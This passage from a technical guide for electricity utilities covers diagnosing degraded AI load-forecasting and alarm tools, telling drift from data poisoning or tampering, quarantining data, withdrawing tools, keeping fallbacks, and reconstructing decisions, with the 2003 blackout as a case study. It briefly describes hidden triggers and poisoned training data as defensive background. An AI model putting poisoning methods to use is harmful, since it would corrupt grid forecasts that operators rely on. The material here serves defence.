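A model with a hidden trigger would still pass, because the test days don't contain the trigger. The test days also become less representative as customers add solar panels or data centres connect. Engineers should add new verified days, with two people signing each addition, and score the model separately on the old ones. If a team retrains and retests until a model passes, it may have selected one that only suits those days, so the record should show every attempt.

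### The order of diagnosis

When a model gets worse, engineers should pause automatic retraining and copy the access logs, which some systems overwrite after a few weeks. They can then work through five checks, roughly from the most common causes to the rarest. If they find clear evidence of an intruder, they should call the security team immediately.

1. **Check sensors and data feeds.** Look for flat trends, changed units, wrong clocks, late data and recent maintenance.
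2. **Compare regions and meters.** An error in one district suggests a local cause. An error everywhere suggests a shared input, such as the weather feed, or a general change in demand.
3. **Look for a known change in weather, customers or equipment.** *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) lists each alarm from its detector beside documented events near the estimated start of the shift, such as pandemic restrictions. A utility can do the same with its outage log and list of new connections. The size and direction of the error should fit the event as well as the date, since something happens on a large network nearly every week.
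4. **Test the previous model on the same data.** If only the new model does badly, the trouble probably came in with its training data or software. If both do badly, the live data or the network has probably changed.
5. **Examine access records.** Find out who has changed the data, the training software or the model since the last good result, and compare the training set with its signed snapshot.

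The fourth check can mislead if somebody poisoned the previous model too, so an older one is also worth trying. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) reports that poisoned records became easier to distinguish from clean ones when researchers compared the current model with a version from further back.

Suppose a load forecast is 600 MW too low on three hot afternoons. The sensors are sound and the error appears in every district. No large customer has connected, and new solar panels would have made the forecast too high. The previous model, run on the same afternoons, is only 150 MW too low, which points to the spring retraining. The training set no longer matches its snapshot, and according to the log, a contractor's account changed 30 hot-hour records at 2 am. That looks like tampering, but the contractor may have run a faulty correction script overnight,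 so someone has to ask them.

### Signs of drift, faults and tampering

| What engineers find | What it favours | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Errors grow slowly across many districts | Drift | An attacker can shift readings a little each week |
| Errors begin with a known event | Drift | The event may be a coincidence, or the attacker's cover |
| One meter disagrees with a balance | Faulty instrument | The attacker may control only that meter |
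| A reading is flat or wrong by a constant factor | Faulty instrument | An attacker can repeat an old value or change a setting |
| Several false readings agree with one another | Tampering | They may share a faulty converter or clock |
| Errors appear only when they are most costly | Tampering | Models often have few extreme days to learn from |
| Old records don't match their snapshot | Tampering | Somebody may have made a legitimate correction |
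| An unusual login came before the change | Tampering | It may have been emergency maintenance |

NSA offers a simpler rule: slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. A control room shouldn't rely on this rule. The French lockdown raised forecast errors abruptly without an attacker, and NSA's own examples of drift include a change of units from miles to kilometres, which would be abrupt. A patient attacker can also make changes slowly.

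Drift alarms can't distinguish tampering from ordinary drift either. In one *Online AutoML* (2026) test on data from networks of connected devices, only 1 of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned record. When the attack swapped labels instead of adding noise, none did. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common detection methods also miss real drift that follows certain patterns.

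Tampering is also rare, which weakens any single sign of it. Suppose it causes 1 in 200 cases of a worsening model, and a certain sign appears in 80% of tampering cases but only 5% of the others. Among 200 cases, the sign would appear in 0.8 cases of tampering and 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 innocent ones:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9.95) = 7%

A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to 56%, so it makes sense to look for several signs from separate sources. It also makes sense to preserve evidence even when the chance of an intruder is only 7%.

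### Pausing retraining and quarantining data

Automatic retraining fits the model to whatever data it receives, including false readings. If the outlet meter reads a third too low, the retrained model will predict demand that is too low. Its measured errors then shrink, because engineers check its predictions against the same faulty meter, and the drift alarm stops. An attacker can also exploit automatic retraining. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) examines an attacker who intercepts and alters a data stream to move a continuously updated model towards a target the attacker has chosen.

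When the change is real, as it was in the French lockdown, pausing updates keeps the approved model from adapting. A reasonable compromise is to keep the approved version in service, with a small manual correction if operators need one, and run an updated copy in shadow mode.

Doubtful records should go into quarantine, which removes them from training without deleting them. Each record should keep its original value and carry a reason code and the name of the person who must decide what to do with it. The quarantine should start from the last independent check, not from the day somebody noticed the problem. If a crew verified the outlet meter on 1 March and the balance failed on 8 March, all the meter's readings since 1 March are doubtful.

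Liang's software filled gaps of up to three hours with the last valid reading. For longer gaps of up to 48 hours, it used the median for the same weekday and hour over the previous eight weeks. It left blank anything it couldn't repair. In live operation, the display should mark filled-in values as estimates.

Quarantining suspect data can do more harm than leaving the faults in. The first version of Liang's software withheld 22,033 rows, only 19 of which contained planted faults, and the forecasts were 25% worse than if it had left the faults in. One meter that recorded in coarse steps lost 97.9% of its training year because the software flagged its repeated values as a sign of a stuck sensor. Liang fixed this by setting each building's limits from its own clean history. A utility should also have a person review any storm or freeze data that the software flags for withholding, and should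 use the protected test set to compare models trained with and without the doubtful data.

### Vendors, cloud services and small utilities

When a vendor holds the data, the utility can't do most of these checks alone. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise it to find out where its data is stored and who can view or change it, including from abroad. It should also keep a signed copy of everything it sends, because otherwise only the vendor can show whether the training data later changed.

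NCSC also suggests requiring products to support forensic investigation and security monitoring. Vendors should connect through an intermediate server, and only when they need to. T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* recommends asking, before signing, whose data trained the model and how the vendor will report a compromised component. NSA suggests asking for formal certification that a model's training data contains no known compromised data, but a vendor can truthfully certify this after only a cursory check.

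Some vendors may train one model on many customers' data. *Data Poisoning* describes a version in which each participant keeps its own data and shares only model updates. One bad participant then has less influence, but attackers have more places to get in.

The average American rural electric cooperative has fewer than 25,000 meters and one or two IT staff, according to T&D World. But some of the most useful controls are cheap. A year of hourly system totals is only 8,760 numbers, so a small utility can copy them to a drive each month, calculate a hash with free software and lock the drive in a cabinet. Staff can use a spreadsheet to check a tank or substation balance every morning. They can also switch off automatic retraining and open the vendor's remote access only for agreed work.

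The utility could next add a second weather source and a protected test year. NCSC advises organisations with limited resources to consider how important each device is, whether it has a backup, how long a change would take and which threats are active. It also warns against using obsolete equipment for security, so a server that no longer gets updates shouldn't be used to protect the historian. Authenticated meters can usually wait until the utility replaces the old ones. A data diode can also wait if the only AI tool is a day-ahead forecast, because an employee can export the day's readings by hand.

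## Working without the tool and investigating its failures

Every control room will sometimes have to work without its AI tool, because a data feed has stopped, the model has drifted or engineers suspect tampering. The most dangerous case is a failure that nobody notices. On 14 August 2003, conventional software used by operators in Ohio failed and they did not notice, shortly before a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

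### The 2003 blackout

The blackout began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. MISO, the regional grid operator, was responsible for warning FirstEnergy of dangers on its network. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 pm | MISO's state estimator stops producing valid results |
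| 1:07 pm | An analyst has corrected it but forgets to turn its automatic runs back on |
| 1:31 pm | A 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland trips |
| 2:14 pm | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 2:32 pm | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about a line that has briefly tripped |
| 2:54 pm | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
| 3:05 pm | The first of three major lines trips |
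| 3:08 pm | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 3:32 and 3:41 pm | The second and third lines trip |
| 3:42 pm | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 4:06 pm | A fourth major line trips and the blackout spreads |

MISO's estimator failed because its model showed a line in service that was out. The analyst turned off the automatic five-minute runs while looking for the fault, fixed it, and went to lunch. By the time somebody noticed, at about 2:40 pm, that the runs were still off, another line had tripped. The model still showed that line in service, so the estimator failed again. For most of the afternoon, MISO couldn't calculate which further failures would overload FirstEnergy's network.

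FirstEnergy's alarm software had stalled while processing an alarm. When the main server failed, the software moved to the backup as designed, still stalled, and the backup failed too. Both servers automatically paged IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. After the restart, diagnostics showed every process running, and IT staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms were appearing.

The operators had other clues. Some control room charts had gone flat, and callers from MISO, AEP and a nuclear plant described trouble on the lines. But with no alarms on the screen, the operator who took AEP's first call dismissed it. SCADA was still collecting valid readings, but nobody knew they needed to search them by hand. An operator reported the fault to IT staff 88 minutes after the alarms stopped. By about 3:46 pm, the only way to avert the blackout might have been to disconnect at least 1,500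 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total, and even that may have been too late.

### What carries over to AI tools

When an AI alarm sorter stops working, the operator's screen can look the same as when there are no alarms. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for its own failure. A utility can add one by sending a harmless test alarm through the sorter every five minutes and having separate software display a warning if the test alarm doesn't reach the operator's screen. This tests the whole route, which FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics did not. The backup also has to be different enough from the sorter that it doesn't fail in the same way. A second copy of an AI model protects against a broken server but not against a bad model or a false input.

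Other parts of the case apply less well to AI. FirstEnergy's alarms stopped, whereas a drifting or poisoned model keeps producing plausible outputs and would pass the test-alarm check. MISO's estimator showed a large mismatch when its data was wrong, but many AI models give no such sign. The blackout also had causes unrelated to software. The three lines tripped because they touched overgrown trees, and FirstEnergy didn't routinely run contingency analysis after losing a line or plant.

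Control-room software still fails fairly often. NERC analysed 521 events that utilities reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, or about 93 a year. The events affected energy management systems, the software that includes SCADA and alarms. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a new case study on a "SCADA Failover Event".

### Deciding when to withdraw the tool

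The utility should set its withdrawal triggers before the tool enters service, so that a supervisor doesn't have to argue about them during an emergency. For a load forecast, they might be:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A daily peak error above 6%, three above 4% in a month, or measured load over 400 MW from the forecast for an hour | Withdraw the tool |
| Missing data | Weather data more than six hours old | Withdraw it unless the feed returns within 30 minutes |
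| Inputs out of range | A temperature beyond any in the training data | Compare it with the older method and carry more reserve |
| Suspected tampering | An unexplained change to the model or its training data | Withdraw it, save the logs and call the security team |

Withdrawing the tool isn't always safer. In a record freeze, the older method of forecasting from similar past days has no similar day to draw on, so operators may do best with both forecasts and a large reserve. If engineers suspect that somebody has altered data in the historian, the older method needs a copy from before the suspected change.

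The shift supervisor can withdraw the tool without anyone else's approval, but bringing it back should require evidence from the model owner and approval from the head of control-room operations. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to write incident plans that include ways to bypass or replace an AI system, and to list the other components that rely on it. That list matters because a battery schedule, for example, may keep using the AI forecast after the operator has stopped looking at it.

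The supervisor should tell everyone on shift what has stopped, why, and what to use instead, and ask them to repeat it back. The display should show the replacement forecast under its own name and hide the AI forecast. The supervisor also needs to call anyone outside the room who uses the forecast, and the notice should stay on the handover sheet until the tool is back in service. IT staff should phone the control room whenever they receive a fault message about the tool, and again after any restart.

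### Withdrawing a load forecast

Suppose a utility has a summer peak of about 12,000 MW, close to FirstEnergy's load on the afternoon of the blackout. The standard deviation of forecast errors is 1.5%, or 180 MW, for its AI tool and 2.5%, or 300 MW, for its fallback, the similar-day method. The utility carries twice the standard deviation as reserve for forecast errors, in addition to its reserve for plant failures. If the errors follow a bell curve, demand will exceed the forecast plus the reserve for forecast errors on about one day in forty.

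At 1 pm, measured load has been more than 400 MW above the AI forecast for an hour. The supervisor finds that the weather feed stopped at 5 am and withdraws the tool at 1:10 pm. The AI forecast for the 6 pm peak, 11,600 MW, assumed a high of 30°C, but the weather supplier now expects 34°C. The most similar recent day reached 31°C and 11,700 MW, and each extra degree adds about 150 MW:

11,700 + 3 × 150 = 12,150 MW

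| | AI forecast | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 11,600 MW | 12,150 MW |
| Reserve for forecast errors | 360 MW | 600 MW |
| Total | 11,960 MW | 12,750 MW |

The utility therefore needs another 790 MW. Of this, 550 MW corrects the forecast and 240 MW is extra reserve because the fallback is less accurate. The spare plant takes four hours to start, so the supervisor has until 2 pm to order it. If the load peaks at 12,300 MW, the new schedule leaves 450 MW to spare, whereas the old one would have been 340 MW short.

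If reserve costs $10 per megawatt for each hour, the extra 240 MW costs $14,400 a day over six peak hours. That is cheap compared with the $100,000 an hour that Santee Cooper could pay for emergency power, so a supervisor who has good reason to doubt the tool shouldn't wait for proof. But two weeks without the tool would cost about $200,000, and managers may want it back before it is ready. The utility should therefore agree on the conditions for its return in advance:

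- Engineers can reproduce the failure from the saved inputs and explain it.
- The corrected tool passes the original tests on extreme days.
- In two weeks of shadow mode, including at least three hot days, its errors are no larger than before the failure.
- When engineers deliberately cut the weather feed to a test copy, a warning appears on the operator's screen.

If no hot days occur, the tool can return to service for mild weather only. The tool needs less testing after a short data outage that it correctly reported, and it can return once the data is complete and the operator confirms that the display is right. Rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't have helped here, because that version would have received the same outdated weather data.

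### Keeping the fallback usable

Older software can also become unusable when its licence expires, somebody renames a data feed, or the only engineer who understands it retires. The utility should run it every day in the background and record its errors, which also keeps the reserve calculation up to date. It should run on a different server and get its data without going through the AI tool. It also needs a named owner and a place in the budget, because managers will be tempted to cut a program that nobody normally uses.

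Operators also need to practise working without the AI tool. On one ordinary day a month, the scheduler could prepare the load forecast by the older method while a colleague monitors the AI forecast and steps in if the two forecasts differ by more than 300 MW. If the tool helps with overloads, operators should practise without it in the simulator, where a mistake can't cut off customers. Some sessions should begin with the tool failing halfway through a switching sequence.

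No published study seems to have examined how often operators need to practice working without the tool. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails, but they don't recommend how often to practice. American pipeline companies must by law test their communication plans for manual operation at least once a year, but this requirement doesn't show how often operators need practice to keep their skills. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that performance may decline within three months but can't confirm it.

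Real failures are too rare to give operators enough practice. The events reported to NERC average less than one a year for each of about 140 American control centres. An operator who is on duty a fifth of the time might encounter one every seven or eight years, although voluntary reports probably miss some. Practice every three months is a cautious starting point. A utility could test this interval by having half its operators practise every three months and the other half every six, then comparing their results in the simulator.

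The utility also has to know how long its operators can cope without the tool. Suppose an alarm sorter fails and each operator can check 40 alarms an hour by hand, but spends a quarter of the time on calls and switching. Two operators can then check 60 alarms an hour. They can keep up with 50 an hour, but if a storm produces 90, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After half an hour, 15 alarms are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes to be checked.

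If 15 minutes is the longest acceptable delay, operators can cope for half an hour. A third operator would raise the capacity to 90, but if that person needs 90 minutes to arrive, the utility has to call them in before the storm. The calculation leaves out fatigue and mistakes, so trainers should also run a full shift in the simulator with night-time staffing and record when operators first miss an alarm or a deadline.

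### Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

In the summary of Wilden's October 2026 article for Utility Dive, "one expert" says that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions. The summary doesn't name the expert, so readers can't tell whether the expert sells auditing software or has another interest in the matter. The claim is also an opinion rather than a survey result. A utility can test this on its own tools by choosing a recommendation from three months ago and giving an engineer a day to reconstruct it.

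For the load forecast, the engineer would need records like these:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Expected high of 30°C, received at 5:00 am |
| Model version | Version 4.2, in service since 3 June |
| Output | 11,600 MW at 6 pm, calculated at noon |
| What the operator saw | Forecast page open from 12:40 pm, with no warning about the weather data |
| What the operator did | Withdrew the tool at 1:10 pm and ordered the spare plant at 1:25 pm |

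CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. If the tool issues commands through an operator's account, investigators can't tell whether the operator or the tool closed a breaker.

When utilities record a failure, they are most likely to leave out what the operator saw. This may differ from the tool's output, because the operator may have had a different page open or the screen may have been slow. FirstEnergy's screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but on the day of the 2003 blackout they at times took as long as 59 seconds. A useful record includes which pages were open, the values and warnings on them, and when they last refreshed.

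Handwritten notes need automatic timestamps as well. One FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry for 2:14 pm about the loss of alarms, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force couldn't establish whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. If the operator wrote it then, they knew about the failure almost at once and didn't pass it on.

The Energy Central opinion post *AI Needs a Flight Recorder for the Grid* argues that ordinary logs aren't enough because people can overwrite them or disclose only parts of them. It proposes linking the entries cryptographically, so that each includes a hash of the one before and changing an old entry breaks every later link. An outside service records the time, which makes it hard to rewrite the whole log unnoticed. These measures protect the entries but can't reveal an event that the software never logged. For a day-ahead forecast, a daily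 copy of the log stored where the tool's engineers can't alter it is probably enough.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the supervisor in the load-forecast example had noticed the problem only at 3 pm, too late to start the spare plant, and the utility had to buy emergency power. An investigator could blame the supervisor and stop there. With good records, the investigator can instead change one thing at a time and see whether the result changes:

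| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run the saved model on the saved inputs | 11,600 MW, as logged | The record is complete and the software behaved as it did that day |
| Run it with the correct weather forecast | 12,200 MW | The model was sound and the data was bad |
| Show the original screen to eight other operators | Two notice the problem | The display hid it |
| Show eight more a screen that marks old weather data in amber | Seven notice the problem | A better display would probably have helped |

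If the model had still forecast 11,600 MW with the correct weather, the investigator would look for a model error. If seven of the eight operators had noticed the problem on the original screen, the investigator would look more closely at the supervisor's training, fatigue and workload that day. The operators in the test shouldn't know what happened, and they should have the same phone calls and other work the supervisor had. Otherwise, they will find the problem more easily than the supervisor could have.

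A failure can have more than one cause. The supervisor in this version had two hours to notice that measured load was above the forecast, and missing it was an error. But telling the supervisor to be more careful would leave the next shift open to the same mistake. The investigator should ask why nothing else caught the problem. Perhaps the vendor's software reused old temperatures without a warning, the acceptance tests never included a lost feed, and the weather supplier sent its outage notice to an address that nobody read. Each needs its own correction and a person responsible for making it.

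In 2004 the task force took a similarly broad view, grouping the causes in Ohio under FirstEnergy's inadequate understanding of its system, its inadequate awareness of conditions that afternoon, its inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional organisations. An inquiry that stopped at the operator who dismissed AEP's call would have missed most of these. A study for the investigation found that FirstEnergy's tree trimming was within common industry practice, and concluded that this practice needed significant improvement. Investigators of an AI failure may likewise find that a utility ran all the usual tests but that they were too weak.
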